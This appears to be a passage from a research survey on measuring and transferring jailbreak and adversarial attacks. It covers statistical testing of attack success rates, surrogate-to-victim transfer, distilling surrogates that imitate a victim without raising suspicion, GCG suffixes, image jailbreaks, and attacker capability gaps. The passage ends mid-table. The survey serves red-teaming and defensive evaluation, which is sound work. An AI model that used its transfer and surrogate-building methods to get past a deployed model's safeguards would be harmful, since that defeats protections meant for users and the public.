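Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor test when both victims received the same requests. Some requests are easy on almost any model, so the results are linked. McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the two victims differed. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests against victim A and 40 against victim B:

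| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on both | 38 | 20 |
| Succeeded only on A | 12 | 2 + 28 = 30 |
| Succeeded only on B | 2 | 20 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.013 | 0.20 |

In both cases, the separate intervals are about 40% to 60% for A and 31% to 50% for B, so they overlap. But in the first case, 12 of the 14 differences are in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance if the victims were equally vulnerable. In the second case, a split of 30 to 20 could easily be chance. The two success rates alone don't show which case applies, so researchers need to publish the outcome of each request.

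Ten victims form 45 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten victims were equally vulnerable. *PACE* specifies McNemar's test with the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons.

Sending the same requests to every victim also affects the uncertainty of an average over victims. If 100 requests are each sent to ten victims, the 1,000 outcomes are not independent. One solution is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the requests with replacement and recalculates the average, keeping each request's results on all ten victims together. Requests that are variations on one theme should also be resampled as a group, which is why *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, resamples cases instead of individual queries. The bootstrap interval covers uncertainty about the requests, but not about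 how the attack would do on other victims.

### What a zero shows

An attack that fails on every request in a test may still have a non-zero success rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no successes on 520 independent requests gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, there would still be a 59% chance of seeing no successes in 520 requests. Comparing two low rates takes far more data. Researchers would need about 3,679 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

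Similar requests, like similar victims, provide less information than independent ones. In groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur also counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, so a tester who fails with 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has recorded zero successes in one trial.

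A success rate of zero also applies only to the attack that produced it. In one test by Limbach and colleagues, Best-of-N failed on all 60 requests, with 512 attempts at each, against a Llama 3 8B model trained to resist attacks. Their own attacker succeeded on 55% of the same requests with the same number of attempts.

To show that an attack could have worked, researchers can run it against a model they know to be vulnerable. Kaur calls this a positive control. They also need to know how often the attack works on models with an acceptable level of safety. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, so even one failed campaign is good evidence of safety. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely.

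When a defence surrounds the victim, an attack success rate of zero could be due to either the defence or the victim itself. In one of Shen and colleagues' runs, all 30 attacks failed against a chatbot with a deliberately weak defence, but the chatbot had refused every attack itself and the defence had blocked none. With a different chatbot behind a defence of the same simple design, the attacker succeeded in 70% of rounds.

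The judge can also wrongly give an attack a success rate of zero. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak that had a 0% success rate on every model when the judge searched for set phrases, but a rate as high as 43%, even on GPT models, with a different judge.

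## Why do attacks transfer to some hidden models and not to others?

An attack developed on a surrogate exploits the surrogate's mistakes, so it should transfer to victims that make the same mistakes. Predicting which victims those are is harder. Researchers have looked for clues in the models' gradients, training and internal representations. They have also tested whether attackers do better with more surrogates.

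### Sensitive victims, aligned gradients and smooth surrogates

In 2018, Demontis and colleagues worked out what transfer depends on when the attacker uses a surrogate's gradient. They measured an attack's effect by how much it raised the victim's error. For a small change to the input, the increase is approximately:

increase in error ≈ ε · G · R

Here ε is the size of the change, and G is the length of the victim's gradient, which measures how sensitive the victim's error is to its input. R is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, so it is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A white-box attacker uses the victim's own gradient, so R is 1 and the increase reaches its maximum of ε · G.

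An attack can therefore do more damage to a victim that resembles the surrogate less. If ε is 0.5, the increase is 0.6 for a victim with G = 4 and R = 0.3, but only 0.45 for one with G = 1 and R = 0.9.

An attack is also more likely to transfer if the surrogate's error changes smoothly. The attacker looks for a change that makes this error as large as possible. If the error rises and falls erratically, the attacker may settle on a peak that would vanish if the surrogate had learned from slightly different data, and that the victim probably doesn't have. Demontis and colleagues trained the same kind of surrogate on different samples of data and measured how much its error at a given point varied.

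The researchers tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the victim on 5,900 digits and the surrogate on 5,900 others. They made a simple and a complex version of each kind of classifier, mostly by varying the strength of regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier fits its training data. Simple victims were harder to attack than complex ones of the same kind, and simple surrogates generally produced attacks that transferred better. This held even for surrogates trained on a fifth of the data. Tests on Android malware, in which the attacker could add features to a program but not remove any, gave broadly the same results.

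Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, fit this pattern less well. They were easy to fool on digits. One tree, for example, tested whether a certain pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack raised that value from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes almost every pixel slightly is likely to cross some such threshold in every tree. On malware, where the attack changed only a few features, random forests were much more robust. So a victim's vulnerability depends partly on the kind of change the attacker makes.

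In poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the victim's training data, the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the victim, so the advice about simple surrogates didn't apply there either. In some cases, an attack computed on a surrogate did more damage than one computed on the victim.

An outsider can't calculate R for a hidden victim because the calculation requires the victim's gradient. The theory is better at explaining transfer results than at predicting them, although it gives attackers a reason to prefer smooth surrogates.

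### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training, a common defence for image classifiers, adds attacked images to a model's training data. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether this also affects how useful a model is as a surrogate. They computed attacks on four small network designs and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each design. The table shows the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 altered photographs, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

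| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training protected victims reasonably well against attacks from ordinary surrogates, but poorly against attacks from surrogates that were also adversarially trained. A test that used only ordinary surrogates would have made the defence look much better than it was.

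The adversarially trained models in the wider collection labelled only 50% to 72% of unaltered photographs correctly, so some of the victims' errors had nothing to do with the attack. The attack could also change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255, compared with 2 during the defensive training, so the 13.16% doesn't show that the defence fails against changes of the size it was built for.

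Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models rely on features that many models share. They used a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a classifier's output. In a photograph of an ostrich, it highlighted the head, body and legs for the adversarially trained network, and feather texture and patches of background for the ordinary one. Their explanation is plausible, but a few highlighted pictures are weak evidence for it. Adversarial training also tends to make a network's output smoother, so Demontis and colleagues' theory might explain the result without reference to visual concepts.

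Some ordinary surrogates also did well against victims from the same model family, such as DenseNet121 against DenseNet201 and ViT-Tiny against ViT-Base. An attacker who knows the victim's design can look for a surrogate from the same family, but one who doesn't would probably do better with an adversarially trained surrogate.

### Language models that represent text alike

Language models differ too much in size and design for a direct comparison of their gradients. Angell and colleagues instead compared how 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families organise harmless text internally. For each pair of models, they:

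1. gave both models the same 10,000 ordinary instructions;
2. recorded each model's internal representation of each instruction, a long list of numbers, about 80% of the way through its layers;
3. found the 100 other instructions whose representations were closest to it;
4. compared the two models' lists of neighbours.

With N₁ and N₂ as the sets of neighbour links in the two models, their similarity is:

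similarity = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|

The numerator counts links found in both models, and the denominator counts links found in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Two models with unrelated representations would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, for a similarity of 0.005. Similarities above 0.5 were rare. The measure uses only harmless instructions so that it doesn't simply detect whether two models refuse the same things.

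Angell and colleagues then compared these similarities with the AUROC values for their 380 ordered pairs. The AUROC measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the source (its average score over ten answers) predicts success on the victim. Strength on the source was a better predictor when the models were more similar. No very similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity seems to be enough for strong jailbreaks to transfer, but it isn't necessary.

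Averaging ten answers matters because the same prompt can produce very different results. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. An attacker who tried such a prompt only once on the surrogate might wrongly discard it or wrongly expect it to work reliably.

The evidence is weaker than 380 pairs would suggest. Only 190 of the data points are distinct, because the similarity and the averaged AUROC are the same whichever model comes first. The researchers report a much tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models, or 15 pairs, are that large. Three of the six are versions of Llama 70B and two are Qwen2.5 models, so it is hard to tell whether similar representations or shared ancestry explains the transfer. The researchers also measured representations at 80% depth because that predicted transfer best, which may have made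 the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would be on new models.

The conference version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that jailbreaks in which the model plays a character transfer far more often than those that encode the request in a cipher. It suggests that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Differences in ability could also contribute, since a cipher can't work on a model that can't decode it. The models ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, so this probably affected transfer between some pairs.

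An outsider can't read a commercial model's internal representations, but may be able to compare models by their behaviour. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) use results from models already tested to predict how susceptible others are. They applied this approach to 79 models from 24 providers.

### Training a surrogate to imitate the victim

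Similarity and transfer could be correlated because they share a common cause, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to increase similarity directly by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another's answers. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B to imitate Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B. They then used each student as the surrogate and the model it imitated as the victim.

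Each student learned from the victim's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The researchers mixed in 5,120 of the student's own earlier refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing such requests. They never sent the victim a harmful request during training, so a real attacker could prepare a surrogate this way without sending anything suspicious.

Similarity between Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning they shared about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of 44. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distilling one Llama model into another had almost no effect on their similarity, perhaps because models in the same family have already learned from the same data or from each other.

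Transfer also improved after distillation. The researchers selected jailbreaks that were strong on the student and averaged their highest scores on the victim. This average rose in all three pairs, whatever cut-off they used for a strong jailbreak. New gradient-based attacks computed on the students after distillation always transferred better than those computed before.

The paper concludes that greater similarity *causes* more transfer. The experiment supports this but doesn't rule out another explanation. Training the student also changes which jailbreaks count as strong on it. If the 5,120 refusals made the student harder to break, only the most effective jailbreaks would still pass the cut-off, and these would do better on almost any victim. Changes in transfer also didn't closely follow changes in similarity, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at a single layer.

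A useful control would be a second student that receives the same training but imitates a different model. If it produced equally good attacks on the original victim, the first student's resemblance to that victim would explain little of the gain. Each of the three pairs also had only one training configuration, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### How much do more surrogates help?

An attacker can compute an attack that works on many surrogates at once, instead of looking for one surrogate that resembles the victim. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured the benefit for image classifiers in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They used between 1 and 64 surrogates, chosen at random from a varied pool, and tested the attacks on seven victims with different designs. The attack had to make the victim give each of 100 photographs a particular wrong label, such as "cat"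 or "ship".

The attack success rate rose roughly in line with:

ASR = α · log T + C

T is the number of surrogates, C is the success rate with a single surrogate, and α determines how quickly success improves. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of T adds the same amount, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. The formula must eventually fail, since success can't exceed 100%. For an easier attack, in which any wrong label counted as a success, the researchers had to limit pixel changes to 2 steps out of 255 to keep the success rate from quickly levelling off near 100%.

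When the researchers used only a few surrogates, results varied widely depending on which ones they had drawn. An experiment that compares one set of two surrogates with one set of four could easily show no benefit from adding surrogates, or a very large one.

The simplest way to combine surrogates is to average their gradients, but gradients of ordinary classifiers often point in nearly random directions and partly cancel out. If 30 gradients of equal length were unrelated, their average would be about 18% (1/√30) as long as each one. Liu and colleagues found that the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as they added models. They avoided this by using methods that look for changes to which several surrogates are vulnerable. Simple averaging also improved with more surrogates, but it did worse than these methods and didn't follow the formula.

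Liu and colleagues motivate their experiments with a theorem. It assumes that the surrogates are independent random draws from the population of models the attacker wants to fool. As the number of surrogates, T, grows, the attack computed on them then approaches the best possible attack on that population. The distance between the two attacks shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the shortfall in the computed attack's average effect shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

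Real models don't satisfy this assumption. The surrogates and victims were all public models trained on ImageNet, so they had much in common. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the theorem only as a sign that the attack should converge, not as a derivation of their formula. Even if the assumption held, the theorem would only describe the average over a population, so an unusual victim could still resist the attack.

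The attack nevertheless worked on quite different victims. Liu and colleagues used 12 image encoders from the CLIP family as surrogates to alter photographs so that commercial models would describe an object that wasn't there. They highlight a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4o, but this depends on the object and on how much the pixels may change. With changes of up to 16 steps out of 255, a cat appeared in 99% of GPT-4o's descriptions when it was the target object, and a car in only 52%. Over five objects, the average was 86% for GPT-4o and 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers halved the permitted change, the averages fell to 47% and 38%.

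### Suffixes that worked less widely than hoped

In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues made the best-known claim of transfer between language models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced GCG. They used the gradients of open models to find suffixes that also worked on commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude.

Later researchers had less success. Meade, Patel and Reddy replied in 2024 with *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Angell and colleagues cite it as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models whose safety training uses human preferences between answers. This inconsistency fits Demontis and colleagues' point that transfer depends on the victim's vulnerability as well as its resemblance to the surrogate.

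Suffixes may also fail for reasons unrelated to the victim model. In a discussion of *jailbreak steering generalization* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a reader noticed that published GCG suffixes had worked only about 3% of the time on the open model Vicuna-13B, while the 2023 paper had reported more than 95%. The researchers replied that they had relied too much on the claim of transferability and hadn't reoptimised the suffixes for their model and requests. When they did, the suffixes worked about as well as other effective jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues had developed suffixes on a Vicuna model, so the new requests may have been a bigger obstacle than the model.

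*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* links transfer to the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had found to accompany refusal. Suffixes transferred more often when they pushed the model further from this direction. Transfer also depended on how strongly the request triggered the refusal direction without a suffix, and on how much the suffix shifted the model's activity in other directions. Similarity in meaning between requests mattered much less. These findings concern the strength of an attack more than the resemblance between models, and Angell and colleagues found that both matter.

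### Images that jailbreak only the models they were made for

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can try to jailbreak them with an altered picture. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether such pictures transfer, using more than 40 open models. The pictures reliably jailbroke the models they were computed on but had little or no effect on any others, even when they were computed on eight varied models at once. This differs from earlier findings that altered pictures transfer between classifiers and that jailbreaks transfer between language models.

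Transfer appeared only when surrogate and victim were nearly the same model. The researchers trained variants of one model that differed in a single detail, such as extra training data or more passes through it. Pictures computed on one variant partly worked on others, and pictures computed on two or eight variants worked better. But even pictures computed on eight variants did not transfer to the variant trained in two stages.

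Adding surrogates helped when they already shared weaknesses with the victim, but eight surrogates that didn't share them were no better than one. The number of surrogates and their similarity to the victim therefore can't be treated as separate factors, which limits what we can conclude from Liu and colleagues' formula.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation for why some attacks fail to transfer. Models trained on similar data respond similarly to the same input, so attacks that change the input can transfer. But models encode the same information internally in different ways, so an attack that changes one model's internal representation usually won't work on another.

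They argue that a picture shown to a vision-language model behaves like an attack of the second kind. Many of these models pass the picture through an image encoder and then a "projector", which converts the result into the form the language model uses for words. Projectors differ between models, so the same change to a picture can affect the internals of two models in unrelated ways.

A simple mathematical case shows how two models can agree on every input and still not share this weakness. Let φ(x) be a model's internal representation of an input x, made up of H numbers, and let w be the weights that turn it into an output:

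f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now take a second model with the same representation rotated at random, and rotate its weights to match. It gives the same output as the first for every x, so any attack on the input transfers perfectly. Suppose instead that the attacker adds the most damaging vector of a given size to the first model's representation. Adding the same vector to the second model's representation has, on average, only this fraction of the effect (ignoring its direction):

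√(2 / πH)

With H = 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B, about 1.2% of the effect carries over, and in half of all cases it works against the attacker. The chance that more than a tenth carries over is below three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random seeds. Changes to the pictures transferred to the other networks with little or no loss, but changes to the inner layers mostly failed to transfer. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks hadn't diverged much by that layer.

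The results for language models were similar. The researchers computed "soft prompts", sequences of vectors fed to the model in place of words, which no ordinary user could type. These mostly failed to transfer to other models. But when the researchers fine-tuned one Llama 3B model in several ways, soft prompts transferred consistently among the 13 versions. Corresponding representations in these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

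Some of those independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, another similarity measure, which compares the overall structure of representations and ignores rotation. Angell and colleagues' nearest-neighbour measure also ignores rotation. It would give the two models in the mathematical example the maximum similarity of 1, even though attacks on their representations don't transfer. It is therefore a reasonable measure for text jailbreaks but would be a poor one for soft prompts.

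Gupta and colleagues also tested text attacks on 16 vision-language models. They computed suffixes on two surrogate models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Even a single suffix's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across victims. Success was generally higher when the victim used the same underlying language model as the surrogates, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. Changing the input makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it, which also fits the mixed transfer results for GCG suffixes.

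For pictures, the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and altered the vectors that the projector passes to the language model. These attacks did transfer, which supports the idea that the projector normally prevents transfer. However, someone who can only upload pictures couldn't carry out these attacks.

The explanation is less convincing as a general rule about pictures. Liu and colleagues' altered photographs fooled GPT-4o and Claude, and so did the ones made with VISTA, although those pictures also had to pass through whatever components the commercial models use to process images. But their goal was to make a model identify the wrong object, which an attacker can do by changing visual features that many image encoders detect. A jailbreak picture has to make the language model comply with a harmful request, so its effect must survive the projector. Transfer therefore seems to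 depend less on whether an attack enters as text or pixels than on whether it relies on something that the surrogate and the victim process alike.

The later version of Gupta and colleagues' paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, describes mismatched internal components as a natural defence against transfer. This defence would be fragile, because it depends on developers continuing to build these components separately. Schaeffer and colleagues' attack images transferred between most variants of a single model, so a company that fine-tunes a public vision-language model can't rely on this defence.

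## How large or capable must the attacker be relative to its victims?

In a transfer attack, "attacker size" may refer to the size of the surrogate model on which the attacker prepares its inputs. When a language model writes the attacks, it refers to the size of that model. A good surrogate makes the same mistakes as the victim, but a model that writes attacks must be able to get past the victim's refusals, so the best size for one is a poor guide to the best size for the other.

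### Surrogates of the wrong size

The clearest evidence on surrogate size comes from older work on image classifiers. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained a network to alter photographs so that classifiers would assign the photographs a chosen wrong label, such as "fire truck". They trained the network against one classifier, the surrogate, and tested the altered photographs on others, including larger and smaller members of the same family.

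Transfer got worse as the surrogate and victim differed more in size, whichever was larger. Adversarial photographs made using ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, fooled ResNet-50 more often than they fooled ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 is the weaker classifier.

Among surrogates from different model families, design mattered more than size. The attack succeeded against WideResNet-50 in 78.25% of cases when prepared on ResNet-50, 56.80% when prepared on DenseNet-121 and 32.63% when prepared on VGG-19. VGG-19 has by far the most parameters of the three surrogates, but its design is least like the victim's.

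An attacker who doesn't know the victim's size can prepare the attack on surrogate models of several sizes at once. With four ResNets as surrogates, the success rate against WideResNet-50 rose to 92.63%. Four VGG networks together reached only 48.03%, well below the rate with a single ResNet-50.

There is less evidence for language models. *ContextualJailbreak*'s attacks transferred well from a 70-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one, but a result in one direction doesn't show whether a surrogate closer in size would have done better. In Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments, a 3-billion-parameter surrogate became more useful against a 7-billion-parameter victim after learning to imitate it. This suggests that an attacker can partly make up for a difference in size by making the surrogate behave more like the victim.

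### Attackers that refuse to attack

When a language model writes the attacks, its own safety training can get in the way. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to help jailbreak another model. If r is the share of requests on which the attacker refuses to take part and s is its success rate on the others, then:

ASR = (1 − r) · s

Suppose a large attacker refuses 60% of requests and succeeds on 70% of the rest, while a small one refuses 5% and succeeds on 40% of the rest. Their overall success rates are 28% and 38%, so the small attacker looks better even though the large one succeeds more often on the requests it accepts. The success rate on accepted requests is also an imperfect measure of skill, because those requests may be the mildest and easiest ones.

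Earlier studies mostly avoided the problem of attackers refusing to help by using models with little safety training, such as Vicuna-13B. That leaves too few models to choose from in a study of how an attacker's ability affects its success. Panfilov and colleagues therefore removed the tendency to refuse from all 22 of their attackers, then checked that the modified models would answer harmful requests directly.

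The modification changed scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, by at most 4 percentage points. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, several Qwen2.5 attackers lost 14 to 18 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost almost nothing. The smallest models often produced incoherent or repetitive text afterwards. The study counts an attempt as a failure if the attacker doesn't write a prompt in the required format, so some of the smallest attackers' failures may be due to the modification rather than their original ability.

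### Measuring the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues ran their 22 attackers against 29 victims, for a total of more than 600 pairs. The victims were the unmodified versions of the same 22 models, plus seven closed commercial models. They tested each pair on 50 harmful requests. They gave all victims the same safety-focused system prompt so that they would at least refuse most plain requests.

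The study used PAIR and three other attack methods, with 24 or 25 attempts per request in each:

- TAP revises its prompts after each answer, as PAIR does, but develops several versions at once and keeps the most promising.
- Crescendo builds up to the harmful request over several messages.
- PAP picks from a list of persuasion strategies and doesn't revise its prompts.

TAP was the most effective overall and PAP the least, although PAP did relatively well against the best-protected victims. Panfilov and colleagues found Crescendo weaker than PAIR on the same budget, and suspect that much of its success in the paper that introduced it came from using GPT-4 as the attacker. Measured differences between attack methods can therefore reflect differences between the models that run them.

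The main results come from a version of the study with 27 victims, just over 500 pairs and two methods, PAIR and Crescendo. More capable attackers succeeded more often. The rank correlation between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its average success rate was above 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Scores on the social-science parts of the test predicted success better than scores on the science and engineering parts. This could mean good attackers rely on persuasion, but capable models score well on nearly everything, so it is hard to separate these abilities with a sample of 22 attackers.

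Part of the correlation may come from stronger attackers having more chances to succeed. The study keeps the best method's result for each attacker-victim pair, but the weakest attackers never ran Crescendo, and only the strongest ran TAP against closed victims. With PAIR alone, on a subset of the pairs, the correlation was 0.67. It was 0.62 on a second collection of requests about catastrophic harms, where all attackers had higher success rates.

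### The formula, with its sign corrected

To compare attacker and victim, Panfilov and colleagues convert their MMLU-Pro scores with the logit function:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap is the difference:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(victim's score)

The gap is zero when the two models have equal scores and negative when the victim is more capable. A plain difference in scores would be 0.10 both for an improvement from 0.20 to 0.30 and for one from 0.89 to 0.99. On the logit scale, the first improvement is 0.54 and the second is 2.50, because the second removes almost all of the remaining errors.

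For each victim, the researchers then fitted a straight line:

logit(ASR) = k · gap + b

Here k determines how quickly success rises as the attacker improves, and b determines how often an attacker with the same score as the victim succeeds. On a percentage scale, the line becomes an S-shaped curve.

The paper gives the median line as k = 1.5 and b = −0.7, but the minus sign is misleading. In the paper's table of fits, only one of the 23 victims behind the median line has a value of b as low as −0.7. One of its graphs uses a version of the formula in which b is subtracted, and the median line only makes sense if it follows that version. The line for a typical victim is therefore:

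logit(ASR) = 1.5 × gap + 0.7

An attacker with the same score as its victim then succeeds on about 67% of requests. For an attacker at 0.62, the highest score in the study, and a victim at 0.85:

1. The gap is 0.49 − 1.73 = −1.24.
2. The logit of the success rate is 1.5 × (−1.24) + 0.7 = −1.16.
3. This corresponds to a success rate of about 24%.

Adding −0.7 instead would give 33% for equal scores and 7% for the second case, and make the decline look much more reassuring than it is.

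The slope is also uncertain. Panfilov and colleagues included the plain request in each fit, as if it came from an attacker that scored no better than guessing. Including it probably makes the line too steep, because the plain request was tried only once, compared with about 25 attempts for the real attackers. The line fits the results for the strongest victims much less closely. It explains 29% of the variation in success rates for OpenAI's o3, compared with 82% for Qwen2.5-32B.

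### Does greater ability protect the victim?

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the capability gap between attacker and victim than on the attacker's absolute strength. The fits for individual victims can't show this, because each victim's score is constant and a formula that used only the attacker's score would fit equally well with a different b. The evidence has to come from comparing victims, which is difficult because they also differ in safety training. If the gap captured everything that mattered, b would be about the same for every victim, but it ranges from −4.15 for Llama 2 7B to 2.98 for Qwen2.5-32B.

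The percentages in the table are predicted from the fitted lines of five victims, not measured. They are for a weak attacker, with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.31, and a strong one, with a score of 0.62.

| Victim | Victim's score | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.16 | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 52% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 26% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 40% | 85% |
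| Llama 2 7B | 0.21 | 3% | 12% |

Among the Qwen models, greater capability protects the victim from the weak attacker but barely from the strong one. The more capable of the two Llama 3.1 models is easier for both attackers, which is the opposite of what the capability gap predicts. Llama 2 7B resists the strong attacker despite being much less capable.

Panfilov and colleagues left the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B out of the median line because these models fit the general trend badly. They attribute the resistance of these early Llama models to unusually heavy safety training. Based on Llama 2 7B's own line, an attacker would need a score of about 0.90 to succeed on half the requests, but this estimate is rough because the line fits poorly and the score is far above that of any attacker in the study.

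Other studies have also found that larger victims can be easier to attack. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) compared large and small models from the same families and found success rates about 8 to 12 points higher for the large ones, depending on the set of requests. The paper explains that the attack exploits the victim's ability to reason and follow instructions, which larger models do better. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) found the same pattern in most families it tested, but the larger Llama 3 model was harder to attack than the smaller one. The fitted lines from Panfilov and colleagues show the opposite trend for Llama 3, so the effect of a victim's size apparently depends on the attack as well as the family.

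The capability gap is therefore a useful summary of how well different attackers do against one victim. It is a poor way to predict which of two victims is safer, unless their safety training is known to be similar.

### The judge inside the attack

Researchers often pay for a very capable judge model to give the attacker feedback between attempts. Panfilov and colleagues usually let the attacker model judge its own attempts. To test whether this weakened the attacks, they ran PAIR with Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B as attackers and changed only the judge.

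More capable judges agreed more closely with the separate judge that scored the final results. But the share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts stayed almost constant whichever judge gave the feedback. Better judges helped only in picking out the best prompt, so success rose with the judge's ability when the researchers counted just the prompt it had ranked highest.

A weak judge doesn't matter much if an independent judge later checks every attempt. It matters more to a real attacker who can use only one prompt, for example because a failed attempt would get the account suspended. Both attackers in the test were fairly weak, and a more capable one might make better use of good feedback.

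### A forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues also used the median line to predict how well human attackers will do against future models. They represented a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. With the corrected sign, the line gives a success rate of about 67% against an equally capable victim, 39% against a victim scoring 0.95 and 5% against one scoring 0.99.

The study had no human attackers, so this prediction depends on treating a person as a language model with the same test score. It also requires extrapolation, because no attacker in the study was as capable as any of the closed victims. The logit scale also magnifies small differences near the top of the test. Raising a victim's score from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the predicted success rate by 34 points, but at that level a few badly written questions could easily change the score.

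People also have the advantage of carrying what they learn from one request over to the next, while the simulated attackers start afresh each time, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, people broke even the most robust model in about a third of the scenarios. The general direction of the forecast is plausible, but human attackers could stay useful for much longer than the line implies.

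### A small attacker that beat larger ones

Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, found that the smallest of their eight attackers was the most successful. Each attacker read a short passage and wrote questions about it, some with a false premise, rather than trying to get past refusals. An attack succeeded if a majority of three judge models rated the victim's answer unfaithful to the passage. Each attacker wrote 1,500 questions for each of two victims.

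| Attacker | Success against Llama 3.1 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.27% | 13.00% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 7.47% | 6.67% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.93% | 4.33% |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.67% | 7.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.47% | 1.67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.20% | 2.93% |

Phi-3.5-mini has fewer than 4 billion parameters, but was clearly a better attacker than Qwen2-72B. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals don't overlap for either victim. Within the Qwen and Llama families, however, the larger attacker did better against both victims. Comparing models from different families would have hidden this effect.

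It's less clear that Phi-3.5-mini is a better attacker. Small models may write more questions that are confused or that the passage can't answer, and a victim that tries to answer such a question may go beyond the passage. The study doesn't report checking whether the questions were sensible. The judges' majority vote also agreed poorly with GPT-4o's verdicts, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.325 out of 1. With success rates this low, a modest number of wrong verdicts could account for much of the difference between attackers.

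The attackers also received no feedback, so being good at learning from failure gave them no advantage. Alotaibi and colleagues did not remove their attackers' tendency to refuse, so some of the more heavily safety-trained models may have written milder questions than requested, although the results can't confirm this. The study doesn't contradict the trend among jailbreak attackers, but it shows that a ranking of attackers by size or general ability may not hold for a different task.

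### What training and reasoning can replace

In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) trained a small attacker to do the job of a much larger one. The victims were agents that could use tools such as email, banking and social media. The attacker started from a risky task. After each failure, it saw the full record of what the agent had done and rewrote the task, up to three times.

The researchers first had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, attack agents based on GPT-5-mini. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate R1's successful attempts, then trained it further by rewarding its own successes. They also wrote a structured prompt that made the attacker organise its reasoning under fixed headings. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded on tasks that the agent had originally refused. The last column also includes two victims with an added safety instruction.

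| Attacker | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Average over five victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.9% | 25.5% | 36.8% | 25.4% |
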